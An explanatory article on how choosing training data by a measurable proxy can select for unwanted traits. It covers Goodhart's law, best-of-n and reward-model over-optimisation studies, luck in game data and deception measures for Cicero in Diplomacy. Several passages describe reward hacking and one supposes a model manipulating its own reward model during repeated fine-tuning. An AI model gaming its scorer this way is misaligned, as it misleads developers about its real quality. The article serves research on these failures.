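# When the measure used to choose training data selects for the wrong quality

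## Choosing training data by a measurable stand-in

Training data selection is the step in building an AI model where developers choose the examples it will learn from. They usually have far more material than they want to use, so they need a rule for deciding what to keep. For example, they might keep web pages that a scoring program rates highly, worked solutions whose final answer is right, or games that strong players won. The rule, or the score behind it, is the selection criterion. The target quality is the property that developers want the finished model to have. It is often something like honesty or sound reasoning, which nobody can easily measure in a document. The criterion therefore generally uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target quality.

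Proxies are common outside AI. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Each is related to what people care about but leaves part of it out. When a developer selects data using a proxy, whatever else goes with a high score also enters the training data.

### How examples shape a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, at each position in the example texts, the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning does it again on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes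 fine-tuning as training a model to imitate those examples.

The same method works for actions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded human games, trains an agent to give high probability to the human player's next action, and compares this directly to training a language model. This is usually called behaviour cloning.

Fine-tuning moves the model towards the mix of examples it is trained on, without marking any example as good or bad. Lambert (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that minimising the fine-tuning loss is the same as minimising a standard measure of the gap between the probability distributions of the training examples and the model's outputs. Changing the mix of examples therefore changes the model's behaviour. If a quarter of the examples open with an apology, a model that fits them well will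 open with an apology about a quarter of the time.

This is why selection can act like a reward even when nobody computes one during training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, writes the objective for training on filtered data as

J(π) = Σ μ(τ) R(τ) log π(τ)

where τ is an example, μ(τ) is how common it is, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability the model gives it. The sum runs only over examples with positive reward. Set every one of those rewards to +1 and the formula becomes ordinary fine-tuning. Read in the other direction, a developer who throws out some examples and trains on the rest has paid a reward of 1 for meeting the criterion and 0 for missing it. The payment also covers the whole example. Every sentence in a transcript that passes the filter gets the same push, including sentences that did nothing to help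 it pass.

### Where selection happens

Data selection starts before pretraining. Raw web text contains a lot of spam, boilerplate and duplication, so developers filter it heavily. They commonly use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, often by its resemblance to text they already consider good, such as encyclopaedia articles. They keep documents that score above some threshold. The classifier measures resemblance, which the developers hope tracks usefulness.

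Developers can select training data again once a model can produce its own text. In best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs from the model for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, or a program that checks the answer. Lambert stresses that best-of-n alone doesn't change the model, only which answer the user sees. In rejection fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on those of its own outputs that met the selection criterion. Lambert, who uses the older name "rejection sampling", reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt.

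A small change in the selection rule can drop a whole prompt from the training data. Lambert works through a case with five prompts and four outputs for each. Keeping the best output for each prompt gives five training examples. Keeping the five best outputs overall also gives five, but two of them answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth, whose best output scored only 0.6. If low scores tend to go with hard prompts, which seems likely, a developer using the second rule would be training on the easier part of the set without having decided to.

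For mathematics and similar subjects, the criterion is often a correct-answer filter, which keeps a worked solution only if its final answer is right. In the procedure *UFT* (2025) describes, the model writes several chains of reasoning for a problem, and the one that reaches the correct answer goes into the fine-tuning data. *CUA-Master* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate a computer for a user, fine-tuning them on runs that passed verification. It does this over several rounds, each time adding the new runs to the old ones and restarting from the same base model to avoid drift.

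Developers can also select from other players' records. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the general form, in which the developer keeps only the high-quality demonstrations, as measured by reward, and imitates them. A strict filter leaves less data to learn from. *AlphaStar Unplugged* addressed this by training first on all the games and then, at a lower learning rate, on top-tier games only, which generalised better than training on either set alone.

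"Win rate" has two meanings in this literature. In a game, it is the share of matches a player wins, and the rules determine who won. For a chat assistant, it is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a judge preferred its answer to a rival's. The judge may be a person or a language model, called an LLM judge. Both kinds of win rate depend on the opponents, but an assistant's also depends on the judge's taste.

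### An example with negotiators

Suppose a developer wants a model that negotiates skilfully and honestly. The developer has transcripts from 1,000 people who played a two-sided bargaining game, and keeps only the transcripts of players who won. The target quality is honest skill, the proxy is winning, and the selection criterion is "this player won". A correlated trait is a property other than the target quality that goes with a high proxy score, and so becomes more common in the data after selection. Lying about one's other offers is a correlated trait if it helps players win.

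Invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Half the players are skilled, and a fifth of each half lie. Skilled liars win 90% of their games, skilled honest players 60%, unskilled liars 60%, and unskilled honest players 27.5%. The average win rate across all players is 50%, or one winner per two-player game. The last column covers a stricter rule, under which the developer keeps only players who win five games in a row at the same odds.

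| | All players | Won one game | Won five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players kept | 1,000 | 500 | about 99 |
| Skilled | 50% | 66% | 91% |
| Lied | 20% | 30% | 68% |
| Skilled and honest | 40% | 48% | 32% |

A model that faithfully imitates the winners of one game will lie in about 30% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for a model trained on everybody. Nobody rewarded lying, and the developer may never have thought about it. In the last column, the selection pressure (how strict the selection is) is higher, and lying rises to 68%. Real players may not behave like these ones. Researchers have studied whether lying helps people win at all in games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiated alliances.

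### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this family of problems, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money in the British economy had a fairly stable relationship to incomes and interest rates. The Bank chose a broad measure of money, £M3, as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used Goodhart's work as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending in 1971. Broad money then grew much faster in 1972 and 1973 than the relationship predicted. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years of its estimation, while the equation for a narrower measure held up. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the measure the central bank preferred was nearly always the one that went most badly wrong.

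Goodhart turned this observation into a joking footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that a statistical pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year and identifies one of them, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The best-known version of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) attributes that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

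Goodhart's own explanation of the monetary case is largely that banks, once free of the controls, changed their behaviour and competed for deposits by offering better interest rates. In the data selection example, the negotiators did not react to the measure, because their transcripts already existed when the developer chose among them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Two of the four kinds it distinguishes need only selection, not a reaction. Repeated rejection fine-tuning can fall somewhere between selection and reaction, since the model that writes the later candidates may already have learned from the earlier selection.

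### Three outcomes that people run together

People cite Goodhart's law for at least three different results, and the remedies for them differ.

The mildest outcome is that the target quality improves, but by less than the proxy. In the table, keeping the winners of one game raises the share of winning transcripts from 50% to 100%, but the share of skilled players only from 50% to 66%. Some shortfall is close to unavoidable, because a high score on an imperfect measure is partly luck. The target quality can also stop improving while the proxy continues to rise. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preference judgements in two, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. El-Mhamdi and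 Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the term weak Goodhart for this situation, in which pushing the measure further neither helps nor harms the goal.

The target can also improve while something else gets worse. If the developer had asked only for skill, the middle column of the table would meet the developer's goal, with more lying as a side effect. Formal work on Goodhart's law tends to leave out this case. The models of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and of Majka and El-Mhamdi contain one goal, one measure and the discrepancy between them, so they have no variable for a trait the developer never specified.

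The third result is that the target itself gets worse, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart. The bottom row of the table shows how this can happen by selection alone. The share of players who are both skilled and honest rises from 40% to 48% under the loose criterion, then falls to 32% under the strict one, because five straight wins are much easier for liars. There is evidence of the same rise and fall in real models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised against an imperfect reward model and found that performance, as scored by a stronger reward model, could eventually drop in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The stronger model is still a proxy, so the result is strictly a decline on a better proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's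 book, gives the likely reason for the drop in best-of-n, which is that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out that an over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, including on new examples. Testing on held-out data with the same proxy will therefore not reveal the problem.

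Whether the second or third outcome occurs can depend on the starting point. Neth gives an example in which a limited budget is spent on happiness and beauty. True value is the sum of the two, but the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 2 units of each, maximising the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so total value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Starting from 3 of each, the result is the same, so total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. The budget forces a trade-off in this example, and choosing among transcripts doesn't necessarily involve one. Still, the example suggests that a filter that helps with poor data could damage data that was already good.

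More lying is a side effect if the developer's target was only skill, but it is a failure to meet the target if the developer wanted honest skill. A developer who watches only the proxy will see the same rise in all three cases.

### Why developers use proxies anyway

Developers choose training data by a measurable stand-in mostly because having experts produce or judge the data is too expensive. *Deep Research* describes collecting expert demonstrations by hand as labour-intensive, costly and difficult to scale, and *UFT* describes similar problems with collecting feedback on each step of a model's reasoning. For example, a modest round of rejection fine-tuning with 1,000 prompts and 30 outputs for each produces 30,000 outputs. An expert who spent five minutes judging the reasoning in each would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and would have to start again for the next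 round. A program that compares final answers can check them all almost at once. In *CUA-Master*, the reinforcement learning stage that follows fine-tuning takes its rewards directly from automatic checks on whether each task succeeded, with no extra human labelling.

Sometimes no better measure is available. Neth grants that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure, and for honesty or good judgement that may usually be the case. Proxies also often work, at least when they are optimized only moderately. Lambert attributes the rise of training on human preferences to its success in making chatbots nicer to use. All of that improvement came through a proxy, because ratings that paid labellers gave in a controlled setting stood in for what users would want later.

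## What the mathematics of selection predicts

One short equation gives the effect of any selection criterion on any trait. Suppose a developer has a large pool of candidate examples and keeps each one with probability w. Under a hard cutoff, w is 1 for examples above the cutoff and 0 for the rest. When selection depends partly on luck, as when the developer keeps a transcript only if the player won, w is between 0 and 1. Let t be the amount of some trait in an example, such as the length of a document, or 1 if a player lied and 0 if not.

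Each example contributes to the kept data in proportion to w, so the mean of t after selection is E[wt]/E[w], where E stands for the average over the whole pool. Before selection the mean was E[t]. Subtracting gives the shift:

E[wt]/E[w] − E[t] = (E[wt] − E[w]E[t]) / E[w] = Cov(w, t) / E[w]

Cov(w, t) is the covariance of w and t, which is positive when examples with more of the trait have a better chance of being kept. E[w] is the share of the pool that the developer keeps. Evolutionary biologists use the same identity, usually called the Price equation, to describe natural selection.

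The example of the invented negotiators provides a quick check. Liars were 20% of the players and won 75% of their games on average, so E[wt] is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Subtracting E[w]E[t], which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, leaves a covariance of 0.05. Dividing that by E[w], the 0.5 of players who won, gives 0.10, so the share of liars rises from 20% to 30%, as in the table.

The derivation holds whatever the developer was aiming for, and whether or not the trait causes the high score. It applies equally to skill and to a habit of opening with an apology. It also covers methods that reweight outputs without discarding any. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that an idealised form of training on human preferences multiplies the probability of each output by a factor, corresponding to w, that is proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward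 and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

Tightening a filter means filtering the survivors again, so the effect of the next step depends on the covariance between the proxy and true quality among the survivors, which can be quite different from the covariance in the original pool. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive a version of this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for a softened best-of-n, which picks among the n outputs at random but favours high scores. True quality peaks at the setting where its covariance with the proxy, measured across the outputs that the rule selects, has dropped to zero.

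### The normal case

Calculating numbers from the identity requires an assumption about how scores and traits vary, usually that they jointly follow a normal distribution. If the developer keeps the top 10% of examples by proxy score, the mean proxy score rises by 1.755 standard deviations. The mean of any other trait rises by 1.755 times its correlation with the proxy, measured in that trait's standard deviations. A target quality with a correlation of 0.5 gains 0.88 standard deviations, and an unwanted trait with a correlation of 0.3 gains 0.53.

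| Share kept | Proxy | Target quality (correlation 0.5) | Unwanted trait (correlation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.798 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| 10% | +1.755 | +0.88 | +0.53 |
| 1% | +2.665 | +1.33 | +0.80 |
| 0.1% | +3.367 | +1.68 | +1.01 |

A shift of 0.53 nearly doubles the share of objectionable examples if an example counts as objectionable when it is at least one standard deviation above average on the unwanted trait. About 16% of the pool meets that threshold, compared with about 31% of the top tenth.

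The ratio between the last two columns is 5 to 3 in every row. In the normal case, a developer who filters harder gets more of both the target and the unwanted trait, in a fixed proportion, so stricter filtering can't remove the problem. The developer would need a different proxy, or a second criterion that acts directly on the unwanted trait.

Other distributions can also produce larger shifts than the normal distribution. For any distribution, a filter that keeps a share p of the pool can move the mean of a trait by at most √((1−p)/p) standard deviations. That limit is 3 at 10% and nearly 10 at 1%, far above the figures in the table. Shifts near the limit are possible if the trait is concentrated in exactly the examples that the filter keeps.

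### Four kinds of failure

When the proxy and the target are jointly normal, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the target as long as the two are positively correlated, although the target improves less than the proxy. This mild result is one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart failure, and the other three can be worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the same four kinds to reward models, and most of its reasoning carries over to data selection.

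Regressional failure is the shortfall in quality caused by random error in the score. Gao and colleagues show that if a document's true quality and the classifier's error are independent and normally distributed, the document's expected true quality equals its score times Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), with both quality and score measured from their averages. With equal variances, a document that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. The developer should still prefer the highest score, and more selection would always help if this were the only kind of failure.

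Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at very high values. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the data used to train a reward model, so the model learned to score length highly. A developer who samples hundreds of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will end up with an answer longer than any in that data, and the extra length may add nothing or make the answer worse. Gao and colleagues report seeing such overlong answers in other experiments.

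Causal failure comes from producing a feature that correlates with quality instead of selecting examples that already have it. Suppose careful solvers tend to write "let me check" and to get the right answer. Keeping existing solutions that contain the phrase would improve the data, because it would favour careful solvers. Prompting a model to insert the phrase everywhere would raise the proxy but probably do little for accuracy. Selecting from existing transcripts can't cause this failure, but a model fine-tuned on them may well learn to write the phrase without becoming more careful, and then generate the candidates for the next round.

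Adversarial failure requires an agent that benefits from a high score. Website owners who know that AI developers favour encyclopaedic prose can write advertisements in that style. In repeated rejection fine-tuning, the agent could be the model itself. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, but warned that the trends they measured might no longer hold once models became capable enough to do so.

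### How heavy tails turn a shortfall into harm

Whether strict selection does harm depends heavily on how often the measure is very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results about this in a model where the measure M equals the goal G plus an error, and the developer keeps the top share α of candidates by M. They assume for most of the paper that the error is independent of the goal.

If the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between M and G among the kept candidates shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang put the rough limit of safe selection at α = exp(−1/(2ε²)), where α is the fraction kept and ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. A proxy with a correlation of 0.99 has an ε² of about 0.02, so the developer could keep as few as one candidate in 50 billion before reaching the limit. Even beyond the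 limit, the goal would not decline.

The result is different when the error follows a power law, a distribution in which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add power-law error. As the developer selects more strictly, the mean of the goal among the selected candidates rises, peaks and then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection. The goal can contribute at most 1 to the score, so at least 49 points of a score of 50 come from error, and such a score carries almost no information about the goal.

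In this setting, selection starts to backfire when α is around ε. At a correlation of 0.99, the developer should keep at least about 14% of candidates, and at 0.9, at least 49%. Keeping only the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. Few developers could hope for a proxy that good, yet many filters keep less than 1%. These thresholds apply when the goal is bounded. If the goal also follows a power law, and its tail is heavier than the error's, the measure becomes more reliable at the top. If the error's tail is heavier, strict selection can still backfire, but in the case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, it does so only when the developer keeps about one candidate in four million.

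Exponential error, whose tail is lighter than a power law's, leads to a plateau for a bounded goal, the weak form of Goodhart's law.

In all of these cases, the worst that selection can do is waste the developer's effort. If the error is independent of the goal, a candidate with a higher G is at least as likely to clear the threshold as one with a lower G. The covariance between w and G therefore can't be negative, so by the covariance identity the mean of the goal can't fall below its starting point. The mean can fall only if the error depends on the goal. It does in the negotiator example, where the share of skilled and honest players drops from 40% to 32%, because lying raises a player's win rate and lowers the player's honesty.

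When the error can depend on the goal, tighter selection can make the selected candidates arbitrarily bad on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the mean of the goal among selected candidates goes to minus infinity as selection tightens. This happens because worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors. Most bad candidates still score badly, but the highest scores go to bad candidates with very large positive errors. Text data could plausibly look a bit like this if a classifier is consistent on ordinary prose and erratic on junk.

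### Best-of-n with three possible outputs

Gans gives a small example in which a model answers a prompt in one of three ways. The true quality of an answer is its acceptability, and the reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature.

| Output | Probability | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

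The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly and is wrong only about an output that appears once in fifty tries. Its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88 across the model's ordinary outputs, so a developer who checked it on a random sample would be satisfied with it.

Gans works through the example for training on human preferences, where optimising hard enough makes the model give the bad output nearly every time. Best-of-n does the same when n is large. It selects the bad output whenever one appears among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It selects the mediocre output only if all n draws are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ, and the good output otherwise.

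| n | Bad output selected | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The first few draws help because they filter out the mediocre output. By n = 4 most of it is gone, and further draws mainly give the bad output more chances to appear. From n = 19 onwards the selected outputs are worse on average than unselected ones, even though the reward rises throughout the table. Lambert reports 10 to 30 outputs per prompt for rejection fine-tuning. With the numbers used here, selecting from 10 would clearly help and selecting from 30 would do harm. Real models have far more than three possible outputs, and the position of the peak depends on the numbers chosen, but selection should commonly remove frequent, obvious faults first and then promote rare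 ones that receive high scores.

Best-of-n selection can multiply a flaw's frequency by at most n, because it can select a flawed output only if at least one of the n draws has the flaw. A flaw found in 1 of every 1,000 outputs can therefore appear in at most a tenth of the outputs selected at n = 100. Repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning raise the limit, since each round starts from the frequencies the previous round produced.

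Researchers usually measure the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability, averaged over the selected outputs. It is zero if selection changes nothing. For years, papers gave the divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In Gans's example, the formula gives 0.64 at n = 4 and 3.62 at n = 100, but the true values are about 0.47 and 3.10.

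The correction usually matters less for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is off by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the model's most likely output, and any particular long output is usually improbable. They also show that the scorer ranks the selected output above an ordinary one at most n/(n+1) of the time. This limit is 80% at n = 4 and 99% at n = 100, so most of the improvement in the scorer's ranking comes at small n.

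The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n applies fairly mild selection pressure. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 draws raises the bound by about 4.6. In the normal model, a divergence of K can raise a quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with a perfect scorer.

### Rise and fall in experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised outputs against the small models while tracking the large model's score.

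The large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants to fit. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, where it still held. That is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data already in hand. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with βd replaced by β log d, and used up far more divergence for the same effect. They attribute part of the shortfall, the part in α, to regressional failure, and the eventual decline mostly to extremal failure. They used the old formula for the divergence, but with outputs this long the error is probably small.

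Larger reward models and more training data both gave a higher peak and a slower decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger had little effect on over-optimisation. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning gave no benefit beyond that of stopping early, though this result may be sensitive to the settings used.

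The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on preference pairs, and uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits those win rates well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only trait involved.

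In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues studied best-of-n in more detail, using 800 prompts with 12,600 outputs each. They treated a reward model trained on human preferences as the true measure of quality and used small reward models, with 44 million parameters, as proxies. They trained the proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% random label noise, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

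True quality sometimes rose and then fell even with clean labels, and this pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. In some runs, true quality dropped from the first step of selection, so the best choice was not to select at all. In others, it stagnated or declined at first and improved only at large n. They suggest, but did not test, that a proxy trained on little data makes errors that vary more sharply from one output to the next, so a small n can bring a gain that reverses as n grows.

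Their theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is also weaker than its name suggests. Under fairly general conditions that include best-of-n, true quality has at most one turning point as pressure increases. Quality can therefore rise and then fall, but it can also follow the other patterns in their data or improve steadily throughout. The theorem is useful because it means a developer who can measure true quality on a sample has at most one turning point to look for.

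In a separate artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy agree with the truth everywhere except among the top 5% of 60,000 outputs, where they reversed the proxy. From about n = 50, the softened version of best-of-n, at its best setting, scored 10% higher than plain best-of-n. Strict selection draws almost entirely on the top 5%, so a proxy can mislead even when it is right about the other 95%.

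The most recent study, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), proves that in a normal model, with a proxy trained on M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, selecting harder brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with the best n chosen for each proxy. The peak gain closely followed √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation across all settings. With the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted about equally well.

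Either way, the returns are poor, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The trend held when noise flipped a third of the labels. This doesn't conflict with the 2025 results, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not the drop after it.

All of these experiments use a reward model or an LLM judge as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out the gap between what human judges prefer and what they actually want. The real decline could start earlier than the curves show.

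### Unselected traits in animal breeding

Animal breeders had to deal with unselected traits long before AI developers did. They choose parents on a few things they can measure, such as egg count, and the offspring differ in other ways as well. Breeders call this a correlated response, and the standard formula for its size is

CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ

Here i is the selection intensity (1.755 for the top 10%), r is the genetic correlation between the selected trait and the other one, and σ is the other trait's standard deviation. The factors h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities and account for the part of each trait that parents don't pass on. Without them, the formula reduces to the normal case above.

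A well-known example is the geneticist William Muir's work on laying hens. Hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes fatally, and a hen's own egg count doesn't include the eggs its victims would have laid. Muir kept or rejected whole families according to how they did together in a shared cage. In his 1996 report, yearly mortality in those cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third.

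The 1996 report compared hens selected on the result for their whole cage with an unselected line in single-hen cages. The popular retelling adds a rival flock of "super-chickens", bred from the most productive individuals, that pecked each other nearly to extinction. The report is therefore good evidence that selecting on the result for the whole cage can reduce deaths, but much weaker evidence that selecting the best individuals had caused them.

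Breeders also have to estimate r from records of related animals, because no formula supplies it. The identity turns a covariance into a shift, but AI developers likewise have to compute the covariance from data, which they can do only for traits that somebody thought to measure. The covariance also depends on the pool of transcripts. A filter can't promote lying in a pool where nobody lies, and if lying lost games, perhaps because opponents remembered it, keeping the winners' transcripts would make the model more honest.

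## What winning measures in games

Games make it easy to check how winning relates to other qualities. The rules determine who won, the records are complete, and researchers can score the same games for something else, such as persuasiveness or play with unfamiliar partners. This second score is an independent measure, meaning that it assesses the target quality but isn't used to select the data, and it often differs from the win rate.

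### Luck

Suppose players choose between a safe action that always earns 1 point and a gamble that wins 5 points a quarter of the time and loses 3 points otherwise. The gamble averages 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 3 = −1 point, so it is the worse choice. A developer has records of 500 safe episodes and 500 gambles, 125 of which won. The developer keeps the episodes with the highest returns and trains a model to imitate them.

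| Episodes kept | Mean return of those episodes | Share that gambled | Mean return of a model that imitates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Top 625 | 1.8 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Top 250 | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| Top 125 | 5 | 100% | −1 |

A loose filter helps because it throws out the gambles that lost. A stricter filter also throws out safe episodes, and the strictest keeps only the gambles that won, even though gambling is the worse action. The returns in the kept data look better each time the filter gets stricter. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a million episodes would give the same proportions.

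The final model does worse than one trained on all the data because luck produces more extreme results for the worse action, as in the case El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that a popular family of methods has this problem. These methods, such as Decision Transformer, train a model to predict a player's next action from the current situation and the return the player eventually got. To get good play, the user asks for the actions that go with a high return. With enough data, this amounts to imitating only the episodes that achieved that return. In the paper's gambling example, the safe action always returns 1, while one of the gambles returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain these two actions equally often, a third of the episodes that returned 1 are gambles, and a model that imitates those episodes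 averages about −0.17.

Another test used Connect Four, against an opponent that played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. The first player can always win with good play, but can also pile pieces on the right and win if the opponent fails to block. Half the training data came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only piled pieces on the right, so both strategies appeared among the wins. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, a transformer given a win as its target averaged 0.80, and a simpler network averaged 0.24. In a shortened version of the tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the transformer reached the goal in 57% of games. Training on all 5 million recorded steps worked no better than training on 5% of them.

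To fix this, Paster and colleagues label each episode with the average return of similar episodes instead of its own return. One network sorts the episodes into groups. It is trained to form groups that help predict the player's actions but don't help predict what the environment will do next, so episodes can't be grouped by whether a gamble paid off. Each episode's label is its group's average return. In the example above, safe episodes get a label of 1 and gambles a label of −1, so filtering on the labels keeps only safe play. With these labels, the transformer averaged 0.99 in Connect Four and reached the goal in 81% of games of 2048. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be sensitive to settings.

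Averaging removes luck from the measure of winning, but winning may still be the wrong measure. Skilled liars win most often among the invented negotiators, so a developer who averaged away all the luck and kept the group that won most often would keep only skilled liars.

### Position and persuasion in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and negotiate before submitting their moves. They compete for supply centres, territories that count towards victory. Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, negotiates in ordinary English and ranked in the top 10% of regular players in an online league. That success could have come from its negotiating or from its tactics.

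Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 180 games, each between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In 60 games the messages were in ordinary English. In another 60, only messages about specific moves went through, and in the last 60 the recipients got random messages from old games.

The choice of power affected results far more than the messages did. Playing France added 2.8 supply centres compared with playing Russia, the median power (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best message condition, in which copies could discuss only moves, added 0.2 (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). A developer who kept the winning transcripts to collect examples of good negotiation would instead get many transcripts from players who happened to have France. Comparing each player only with others who had the same power would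 remove that distortion. The small effect of messages may be partly due to the opponents, since Cicero was hard to persuade.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. It also finished with more supply centres than people playing the same power, although the gap was widest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and narrowest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

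To measure persuasion, researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient had not planned the suggested move but then made it. They also used software to find broken commitments, where a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
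|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero was about half as persuasive with human players as they were with each other, though both tried to persuade in about 8% of messages. It also broke fewer commitments than they did, so winning was not associated with deceit in this case.

The evidence on commitments is weaker than the evidence on persuasion. Only about half the cases that the software flagged as broken commitments were real (a precision of 0.51, compared with 0.81 for persuasion), and it found 71% of the real ones. If the false alarms fell more heavily on human messages, the true difference in broken commitments could be much smaller. The software also missed broader betrayals, such as agreeing to an alliance and then attacking, and it counted honest changes of plan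 as broken commitments.

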